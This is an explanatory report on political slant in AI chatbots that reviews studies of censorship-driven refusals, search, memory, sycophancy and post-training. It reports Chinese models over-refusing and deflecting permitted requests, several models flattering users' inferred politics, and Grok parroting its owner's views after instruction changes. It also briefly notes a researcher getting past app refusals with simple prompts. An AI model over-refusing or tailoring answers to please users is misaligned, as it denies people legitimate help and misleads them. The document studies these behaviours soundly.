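The Chinese model Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in Canada. When the request named Chinese cities instead, Kimi refused and pointed the user to official channels.

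Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising and 32.6% of other requests. They refused 53.7% of requests for help with organising even when it supported the government, which matches the censors' priorities better than a simple dislike of criticism would. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, so they were less selective than the censors in the earlier research. When the researchers asked them to classify requests, three of the models correctly classified such criticism as not mobilising anyone 95.2% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer may refuse too much because the penalty for refusing too little is larger.

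In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about other countries was about 20 percentage points instead of 62. This is partly because models more often deflected in Chinese, avoiding the task without refusing it. They did so in 23% of their Chinese answers but only 2% of their English ones, and a test that counts only refusals would miss these deflections.

The study does not show that Chinese law caused the refusals, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Chinese models also differ from American ones in their training text and training methods. American models also refused far more often when a request concerned China, though no American law requires them to avoid Chinese politics, perhaps because organising there can endanger the user. Law is still the most obvious explanation for the much higher refusal rate among Chinese models.

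Jim Secreto, a former Biden administration official, told AP News that Trump's order resembles China's approach because it uses state power against views the government dislikes, but through contracts instead of direct regulation. A supporter of the order rejected the comparison. China's controls go much further, since it approves models before release and makes companies filter banned subjects. The American order bans no subject and lets companies sell any model to customers outside the federal government.

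### Whether pressure has moved ChatGPT

Conservatives argue that earlier pressure pushed models to the left. Trump complained that AI companies under Biden "had to hire all woke people", The Verge reported, and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, called ChatGPT "programmed to be woke". The best-documented case involves Google, whose Gemini model produced racially diverse pictures of white historical figures in February 2024. Google admitted that it had tuned the model to show a range of people without accounting for such cases. The tuning was deliberate and had a political element, but it concerned pictures, and no law required it. Scholars told Allyn that there was no proof that any major chatbot was intentionally designed to give liberal answers.

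The opposite worry is that companies will now move their models to the right to please the government. Some people who thought Biden went too far on DEI share this worry. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told The American Bazaar that AI companies would end up "just changing their speech to meet the political requirements of the moment". Markey cited Grok, which told a user in May 2025 that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. A chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence, because it may repeat what people have written about it online.

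OpenAI's changes are better documented than its reasons for them. The company rewrote its Model Spec in February 2025 to stress intellectual freedom, and *OpenAI pledges that its models won't censor viewpoints* says this may have been a response to political pressure. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* suggests something similar about the timing of the October evaluation. Both suggestions are inferences. Trump's executive order cannot explain the February rewrite, which came five months earlier, but his election might.

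OpenAI's reported 30% fall in bias for GPT-5 is the only measured change in a model among these examples. The order probably did not cause this fall either, since OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks after Trump signed the order and must have done most of the training beforehand. The score also counts bias in either direction, so the fall does not show a move to the right.

Later models, which OpenAI had time to adjust, do not show a clear shift either. In June 2026, three months after the deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in most of its answers to the Washington Post. Federal pressure had evidently not made the public model neutral on plain political questions. It could have had more effect on the versions OpenAI supplies to agencies, which can have their own instructions and which the Post did not test.

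## Web search, memory and the wording of the question

Training fixes a model's parameters, but each answer also depends on the text supplied with the question. Hidden instructions, notes about the user and web pages can shift an answer, just as the opening of a newsletter or forum post did in the earlier example about taxes. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get answers with different slants.

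### How search brings in a slant

In a web search, the model writes the search terms, a search engine returns a list of pages, and the model chooses which pages to read and which to use in its answer. A slant can enter at each step. If a user asks about taxing the wealthy, a model that searches for "effects of inequality" will find different pages from one that searches for "taxes and business investment", even if the search engine is neutral.

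In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, both with search turned on, whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. Each model was asked three times per race. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, the prompt ended: "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." The counts in the table come from Convovo's public data, which 媒角抵加News's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026) summarises.

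| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Named the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Named the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |

GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok chose the Republican in 92%. As a share of all answers, the figures were 75% and 66%.

The two models also used different sources. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, the social network X in 41% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. The last three have content partnerships with OpenAI, and IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) highlights GPT's use of such outlets. Licensing deals might therefore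 affect answers more through search than through training, although any search engine could easily return such large sites.

GPT more often searched for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok focused on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes looked up only the Democrat. Parikh suspects that both models searched for information to justify a lean they already had.

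Parikh then turned search off for 30 of the races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT chose the Democrat 24 times and the Republican once, and declined to choose five times. Democrats made up 96% of its choices, almost the same share as with search, so search results probably did little to create its preference. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is "in the weights", meaning the parameters it learned in training.

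Parikh attributes Grok's lean to its searches, but the evidence is weaker. Without search, Grok refused to choose in 27 of the 30 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. In a later run of all 479 races, it refused all three times in 441. These refusals show that Grok stopped recommending Republicans, but they don't show whom it would have chosen. Adding the candidates' names could also have changed its behaviour.

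A more open question led Grok to different sources. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models one simple question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days and recorded more than 15,750 answers. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to candidates' own sites. The news outlet GPT used most was the Associated Press. Grok's was the New York Times, which is surprising given Grok's results in the Convovo test. The two studies covered different races, but the contrast suggests that asking for a recommendation changes what a model looks up.

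### Hidden instructions and OpenAI's objection

A company can also place hidden instructions before the user's question. In the Convovo test, each request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens that the researchers had not written and could not see or remove. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions". They could also be something more ordinary, such as a description of the search tool, so they are not evidence that anyone told Grok to favour Republicans.

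OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested its developer interface, or API, which lets other programs use a model without going through ChatGPT. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the API "doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions". The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer Convovo's question.

Other research supports OpenAI's general point. Wang, Baumann and colleagues audited ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) and found that models were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate through the API than in the chatbots. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. Neither result concerns party politics, so neither shows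 whether ChatGPT leans more or less than the model Convovo tested.

Parikh later got around the apps' refusals with simple prompts, and the recommendations largely matched his earlier results. ChatGPT's refusal therefore seems to hide the model's preference without removing it. Most people would never see that preference stated so directly, because they do not try to get around the app's rules.

### What ChatGPT remembers about a user

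ChatGPT's memory uses earlier conversations to tailor later answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. Users can also write custom instructions, which *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes as another way for ChatGPT to retain their opinions and preferences.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) identifies four stages that different memory systems share: storing notes, selecting some for a question, turning them into text, and passing that text to the model. Suppose a user once asked for help with a job application to an oil company. A note about the application is harmless in a chat about interviews. But if the system also selects it when the user asks about carbon taxes, the model may answer as if the user opposes them.

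Models can guess a user's politics from very little information. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) gives an example of a chatbot describing a user as pragmatic and centrist, partly because the user paid attention to health details and evidence. Another response declines to guess because the user has not mentioned politics.

Hagar tested the effect of such notes on the sources that six models cited when they answered questions about the midterms. Only the notes changed across the 3,000 trials, not the search results. A note that the user preferred a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. Notes that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media moved the citations to the political right. The note about distrust also increased citations of sources with misinformation or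 conspiracy theories by 6.3 points, though the effect varied a lot between models. Hagar ran the models in an open-source test program, so the figures show what memory can do but don't estimate its effect in ChatGPT.

Researchers at Princeton tested ChatGPT itself in the four days before the November 2026 election. The Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, and sent questions through the users' own accounts. One question was "How have the tariffs affected the country?" and another was whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the user cared most about the cost of living.

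The researchers asked every question four times in each user's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed, and the repeats let the researchers subtract that random variation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without information on which answers had used memory.

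With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. This average could come from a tiny change in every answer, or from a one-point change in about one answer in twelve and no change in the rest. Memory affected slant most on questions about news.

Individual answers could change much more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

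The change came mostly from what the answers emphasised. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, although the Algorithms+Elections Project reports that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The results are preliminary, and the project says the numbers may change. The comparison may also understate personalisation, because a model often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

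In this audit, memory moved ChatGPT's answers to the left for Democrats and to the right for Republicans. These effects would roughly cancel out among equal numbers of each, so memory alone does not explain why ChatGPT leans left.

### How the wording changes the answer

A user can also introduce a slant without any search or memory. *Framing the Narrative* distinguishes three ways to do so: contested terms, loaded premises and information about the user. Someone who asks "How much does the death tax hurt family farms?" uses a term that opponents of the tax prefer and assumes that the tax does harm. A model that keeps using their vocabulary will draw more on what those opponents have written. A careful answer would give the number of farms that pay the tax before discussing any harm. OpenAI found in an evaluation that its models were less objective when prompts were emotionally charged.

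Post-training can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or consistency. This can happen during RLHF if raters prefer answers that agree with them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* describes sycophancy as a known result of training on human preferences.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five small open models before and after post-training. The models were given questions with known answers and misleading cues, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". The base version of Llama switched from a correct answer to the suggested one 11 times, while the post-trained version did so about 5,950 times. Three of the other models showed a similar pattern, but Qwen's base version switched more often than its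 post-trained one. The questions were not political and most of the cues were not opinions from a user, so this is only indirect evidence about political sycophancy.

### How sycophancy can imitate or hide an ideology

If a model responds to every political questionnaire as though a liberal academic had sent it, and adjusts its answers to match that person's views, it will give left-leaning answers that the researcher may mistake for a fixed ideology. The same model might give a conservative user right-leaning answers, and that user may conclude that it has no left-leaning bias.

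Törnberg and Schimmel tested this idea on six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026). They used 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans strongly disagree. Some prompts began with a statement such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and others gave no identity. On 30 of the most partisan questions, the researchers also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear.

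| Identity in the prompt | Questions on which answers were closer to Democrats' | Share of replies that said the user wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% to 77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% | 19% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest values among the six models, and the last column gives averages. When the researchers asked the models to describe a user who had given no identity, 94% of the replies suggested that the user was a researcher, pollster or academic.

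By the researchers' main measure, the models moved about eight times as far for the conservative identity as for the progressive one. This may be because they already leaned left and had less room to move further left, rather than because of a stronger tendency to accommodate conservatives. Judging by the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive identity moved the share about 60% of the way to 100%, and the conservative one about 60% of the way to zero. Törnberg and Schimmel also think limited room explains the pattern better than a resistance to conservative views.

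Their evidence that models infer a liberal questioner is less convincing. A model may treat its own left-leaning answer as correct and assume that people want the correct answer. It would then report that the user wanted the Democratic answer without having inferred the user's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that models' descriptions of their own reasoning can be unreliable. They consider the left-leaning baseline real, but do not think it measures a fixed ideology independent of the user.

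On a version of the Political Compass scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right), OpenAI's GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47 for the conservative. GPT-4o moved only from −1.12 to −0.50, so it still leaned left.

The models might also have read the Republican's statement as a request to write from a Republican's point of view, which would not be sycophancy. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that all 13 models tested moved towards the politics they associated with a user's identity, even though the prompts did not ask them to play a role. Most also moved towards an opinion the user expressed, but Kimi K2.5 moved away from it. Agreeing with a user's group and agreeing with a user's opinion therefore seem to be partly separate tendencies.

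### Why the Convovo and Princeton results can both be right

Convovo and Princeton appear to disagree about whether OpenAI's models take sides because they asked different questions of different products. Convovo used the API and required the model to name a candidate, while Princeton used people's own ChatGPT accounts, where the model could describe the candidates without choosing one. When the model has to choose, a slight preference is enough to produce a Democrat's name almost every time, but the same preference may change only a few phrases in a description of the candidates.

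Princeton's main result also measures how much memory changes ChatGPT's slant, not how large the slant is without memory. Suppose answers average −0.50 on the judges' scale with memory off, and memory moves them to −0.58 for Democrats and −0.42 for Republicans. The audit would show a small shift towards each user's party, but both groups would still get answers that favour the Democrats. When forced to choose, ChatGPT could still name a Democrat nearly every time.

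Sycophancy could explain part of Convovo's result if GPT assumed the person asking was a Democrat, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. GPT still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, where a voter asking for advice would most likely be a Republican.

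## Which stage of training contributes most

Testing the same model before and after post-training is the most direct way to separate the effects of the training text and post-training. If the base model is neutral and the finished assistant leans left, post-training is the likely cause. If both lean left equally, the training text is more likely. OpenAI does not offer the base versions of its current models, so researchers mostly make this comparison with open models.

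Base models are hard to compare with post-trained models because they continue text instead of answering questions. A base model given "Should taxes on the wealthy rise?" might write another survey question or an argument between forum users. Suppose its answers favour a tax rise 70% of the time, but it answers the question only one time in ten and otherwise picks yes or no at random. It would then favour the rise 52% of the time and look almost neutral. Post-training that taught it to answer questions and nothing else would raise the figure to 70%, and a researcher could mistake this for a change in its politics.

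### OpenAI's early models

In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model gave to each option with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

The score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for how far apart two answers are. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group chooses "a great deal". A model that always chooses the second option would score 0.67 for that group, and one that always chooses the last would score 0. The table compares davinci, a base model from the GPT-3 family, with two post-trained models.

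| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

The base model, davinci, matched liberals and conservatives almost equally well. The post-trained models matched liberals better, by 0.019 for text-davinci-002 and 0.038 for text-davinci-003. They also matched people with high incomes slightly better than people with low incomes, while davinci did the opposite.

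But the post-trained models matched every group less well than davinci did, including liberals, and their scores fell most for conservatives. One reason is that text-davinci-003 usually gave a single option a probability above 99%, whereas people within any group disagree. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as almost a caricature of liberal opinion. The slant also varied by topic, and on religion both post-trained models were closer to conservatives.

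These results suggest that OpenAI's post-training moved its models to the left, but they don't prove it. A base model that handles a question poorly may spread its probability across the options, which would give it similar scores for liberals and conservatives whatever its training text contained. OpenAI also built text-davinci-003 on a later base model than davinci, so the two differ in more than post-training.

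Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) says the study found that models trained only on internet text tend towards conservative, lower-income and less educated views. That summary describes AI21's base models and OpenAI's small model ada better than it does davinci, which showed no clear preference between liberals and conservatives. AI21's post-trained model changed less than OpenAI's and still matched moderates best, so post-training does not always have such a large effect.

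### Twenty-four assistants and five base models

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 assistants, ten times each. Most of the tests placed most of the assistants left of centre, but the Nolan Test classified most of them as moderate.

Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre, but so would random answers. On average, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, and even the valid ones were hard to interpret. In a sample of base-model responses, the sorting program's classifications matched Rozado's own only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the assistants. Rozado therefore considers the base-model results inconclusive. He adds that the training text could give a model a political lean that appears only once it can answer coherently, even if post-training is politically neutral.

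The same study extends Rozado's earlier RightWingGPT experiment to both sides. Rozado trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on about 7.6 million tokens of left-leaning text, including articles from the Atlantic and the New Yorker. He trained another on 6.8 million tokens of right-leaning text, including articles from National Review and extracts from books by Thomas Sowell. Both sets also contained artificial answers to political questions. Each copy shifted in the intended political direction, although the right-leaning set was about 0.002% of the size of the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

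This effect is much stronger than the one Feng's team got by adding partisan text to an older model's pre-training. One likely reason is that Rozado's examples showed the model how to answer political questions, while a model trained on news articles has to infer that. The result is still only evidence of what fine-tuning can do, since OpenAI did not set out to build a left-wing model.

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) tried to make base models easier to test. They showed a model 60 policy questions with a Swiss politician's answers, then had it predict that politician's answer to another question. They repeated this for members of the national parliament and compared the average prediction with the real answers. They counted a model as biased towards a statement if it overestimated support for it.

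For the larger of two Llama models, post-training barely changed the average size of the bias across seven statements, from 9.2 to 9.4 percentage points, but it sometimes changed the direction. For example, about 30% of the politicians agreed with the traditional view that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. The base model overestimated this share at about 51%, and the post-trained model underestimated it at about 3%.

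The base model's 51% could also be close to a random guess, because its predictions across all the statements averaged 55% and varied little. The method had therefore not completely solved the problem of unclear answers. Post-training had a small effect on some models, but it more than doubled the smaller Llama model's average bias, from 12.8 to 28.7 points.

### Which country a model sides with

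*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven open base models with their post-trained versions on disputes between countries. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and the model must say which country acted more justifiably. The researchers inserted 28 pairs of countries into the scenarios and tested the models in English, French and Chinese.

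The researchers swapped the order and roles of the countries, and also asked which one had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name China for one question and its opponent for the other. The main analysis kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models usually switched countries between the two questions.

Preference scores are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The table shows the four Chinese models' scores when tested in English.

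| Model and developer | Base model | Post-trained model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base model had no significant preference, although Alibaba had trained it mainly on Chinese text. After post-training, the odds in China's favour were about 18 to 1. The three Western models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, shifted against China by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven shifts matched the developer's region.

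Seven models are too few to establish a general rule. If the direction of each shift were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives 3.2%, but Qwen accounts for over a third of the total shift. GLM's base model may already have had some post-training, because it behaved very differently from the others. Without GLM, five of the six shifts go in the same direction, and a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance 22% of the time.

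Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. It also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, and disfavoured another called Bretherland. Instructing Qwen to be neutral reduced the preference by about half or less, depending on how the question was worded. When Qwen had to explain its reasoning before choosing, it picked China's side about as often as its opponent's, although the probabilities behind those choices still favoured China by about 2.3 to 1.

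The study's title overstates its results. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training might have revealed preferences the base models already had. Qwen is their best counterexample because its base version nearly always gave one of the two permitted answers, but this shows only that it could follow the format, not that it had judged the dispute. The models also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers could not tell whether developers had intended the shifts.

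### What post-training leaves inside a model

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined a model's internal calculations as well as its answers. Each layer of the model represents text as a long list of numbers. Tam trained a probe, a simple program that reads those numbers, to distinguish tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democratic members. Given one tweet from each party, the probe would correctly identify which was which 93.5% of the time.

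Tam then gave 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would", to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and used the probe to calculate a partisan score for each sentence. The range of scores was 1.753 for the base model and about 0.4 for the post-trained model, less than a quarter as wide. A single sentence about the Heritage Foundation set the upper end of the base model's range. The standard deviation, which depends less on one extreme value, fell from 0.235 to 0.07.

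Post-training also changed what the model wrote. The base model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", but that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". The post-trained model called the abortion debate complex and began listing arguments, and it explained Medicare for All as a policy proposal. Its answers to the other political prompts were similarly balanced.

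In the earlier comparisons, a base model could seem neutral on average because it writes like a progressive after one prompt and like a conservative after another. Post-training would then make any remaining lean easier to detect by making the model more consistent.

Tam argues that post-training left the partisan structure in the model but disconnected it from the model's answers. Tam tested this by adjusting the models' internal numbers while they wrote. When pushed towards anti-Biden rhetoric, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the post-trained model still wrote a balanced description. In earlier work, pushing the same post-trained model along the whole partisan scale did produce partisan text, although sometimes for the side opposite the one intended.

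Tam trained the probe on the post-trained model and acknowledges that its scores may not measure left and right in the base model. Part of the narrower range could reflect a change in how the model represents text. The balanced answers are more convincing evidence because they do not depend on the probe.

Tam suggests that the left-leaning results in other studies may come from forced-choice tests. That could be true of Llama, but it does not explain GPT-5.5's lean in the Washington Post's open-ended test.

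### Example answers and preference training

Post-training has several stages, and researchers can test a model during each. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues did this with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 in *Value Drifts* (2025). They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early and often substantially. On immigration, training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Most of that change came in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, hardly changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 0.15.

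These effects resembled the stances in the datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers normally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so a dataset can change a model's political answers even when it has no political purpose. But Alpaca's answers were supportive across topics, which may reflect a general tendency towards agreement more than a left-leaning view.

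Preference training, which includes RLHF, usually changed the answers less. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers often took the same position and differed mainly in style, so they taught the model little about which position to take. On climate change, however, one method raised support by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues then made pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. A method that trains directly on such pairs changed the models' positions substantially. The reinforcement learning method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT barely changed them, because it penalised the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes. OpenAI has not published the settings it uses for current models, so this result does not show that raters have little effect on ChatGPT.

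Other behaviours appear at different stages. Gupta and colleagues found that misleading cues made the open model OLMo 2 abandon answers it knew 5.3% of the time in the base model and 57.7% of the time after SFT. In contrast, *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a preference for harmless options in a version of OLMo 3.1 did not change during SFT but jumped during preference training.

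A related OLMo model went through the same stages without developing that preference for harmless options. Its preference data compared strong and weak reasoning instead of chat answers. The difference between preferred and rejected answers therefore seems to matter more than the name of the stage. Preference training could create a political slant if those answers treat immigration differently. If they differ only in length, most of the slant will probably come from elsewhere.

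### How much companies' choices matter

Developers train on much of the same web text, so differences between their models can indicate how much their own choices matter. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that all the models it tested scored as left-libertarian on the Political Compass, and suggested that similar training text is the reason. Similar post-training could also be the reason. Rozado points out that some developers fine-tune on text from ChatGPT, which could pass its political lean on to their models, though he doubts that this explains the results for all 24 models he tested.

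A more open-ended test showed clearer differences. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. In a new chat, each model then rated how positive its own description was. This method avoids asking for opinions directly, but a model's ratings of its own descriptions may not reveal its slant.

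Chinese models answering in Chinese rated many Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders higher than American models answering in English did, while the American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher. American models also differed from each other on progressive values, and Google's Gemini was among the most progressive of all the models. Two years later, a newer Gemini nearly always gave both sides in the Washington Post's test. The tests are too different to show how much Gemini changed, but Google was clearly still able to produce a model that gives balanced answers.

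Buyl and colleagues could not separate the effect of post-training from that of developers' other choices. A Chinese company may choose different training text as well as different raters, and the language of the question also affected the results. Their study supports the claim that developers shape the views a model expresses, but it doesn't identify the stage at which they do so.

The best-documented example of deliberate changes comes from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose programmers worked to remove "woke ideology" from Grok's replies, according to PolitiFact. In 2025, the New York Times tested the effect with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters recreated earlier versions of Grok by giving the model the hidden instructions that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically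 pushed Grok’s answers*.

In May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, it replied to a user that right-wing violence had tended to be deadlier, and Musk promised to fix the answer. On 6 July, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims and, Fortune (2025) reports, to treat viewpoints from the media as biased. With those instructions, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

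By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the New York Times findings quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A short instruction could therefore change Grok's politics quickly, but not always in the direction Musk wanted.

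A business version without these instructions gave answers much closer to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. At that time, much of Grok's difference from its rivals evidently came from its instructions rather than its training. The instructions also had unintended effects. After the July change, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI apologised. Grok 4 also searched for Musk's views when users asked for its own. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and the instruction xAI added, which told Grok to rely on independent analysis.

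Musk also planned to change the training text. In June 2025, he said that Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" to correct errors and add missing information, and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports. If xAI did this, Grok's views could influence its successor's pre-training as well as its post-training. The announcement alone does not show how much text xAI replaced.

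Grok still differed from other models in later tests. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-play conversations from −100 for conservative to +100 for liberal. Seven scored between +19 and +39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its answers varied so much that this was not significantly different from zero. In the Swedish election study, Grok scored −0.46 on a third legal gender, on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), while the other five models averaged +0.83.

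In Sweden, Grok still agreed with the other models on the relative merits of many proposals. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), the paper behind those results, reports an average correlation of 0.63 between Grok's positions on 107 proposals and those of the other models, compared with about 0.82 for both Claude and Gemini. In the Convovo test, Grok preferred Republicans only when web search was on.

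xAI's choices could also reach other companies' models through Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that Grok writes. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, used four models to compare 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral, and they found that it favoured politicians on the economic right. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) found that it described Republicans in more conservative terms than Wikipedia did, but on average treated Democrats much the same. A developer that trains on these articles could pick up the slant without using Grok.

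### Which findings apply to ChatGPT

Studies disagree about base models partly because they test different subjects. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as the assistant on welfare, the environment and civil rights, though less clearly. Bladon and Bent tested conflicts between countries, and most base models showed little preference. The web contains many arguments about environmental protection but none about an invented airspace dispute, so a base model has less to copy when asked about the dispute. This may also be why training on additional state media text could change a model's answers about whether China is a democracy, while Qwen's mostly Chinese pre-training left it neutral in the conflicts between countries.

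The type of test matters just as much. Post-training can teach a model to describe both sides and also make it choose more consistently when a tester demands one answer. An open-ended test would then show less bias after post-training, while a forced-choice test would show more. The results are therefore compatible, even though Tam found a more balanced model and Santurkar and colleagues found models closer to liberals.

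Even with a perfect test, each stage's share of the slant would depend on the training settings. In the earlier example of RLHF, the training text gave the answer supporting a tax rise a probability of 70%, or log-odds of 0.85. If 60% of raters prefer that answer, RLHF adds 0.41 to the log-odds at a beta of 1, which raises the probability to about 78%, and 2.03 at a beta of 5, which raises it to about 95%. With the same text and the same raters, RLHF therefore supplies about a third of the final log-odds at the lower beta and about 70% at the higher one. Some of RLHF's share may come from pre-training, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from the language models they are built on.

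The study by Santurkar and colleagues is the most relevant to ChatGPT because it includes models closely related to the first version. It suggests that OpenAI's post-training in 2022 moved models to the left, but it used forced-choice questions, and its base and post-trained models were imperfectly matched. The later change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was also leftward on abortion, but those models differed in training text and size as well as post-training. Rozado's experiment shows that a small amount of fine-tuning can move an OpenAI model left or right. Neither Bladon and Bent nor Tam tested OpenAI models.

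The left lean that models share on domestic issues probably comes mainly from the training text, because the same lean already appears in open corpora and in at least one base model. Post-training seems to have more influence on how much of that lean reaches users. In the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments far more often than Gemini did. Open corpora built in different ways have very similar political content, so differences in web text alone are unlikely to produce a gap that large. A more likely cause is how OpenAI and Google train their models to answer.
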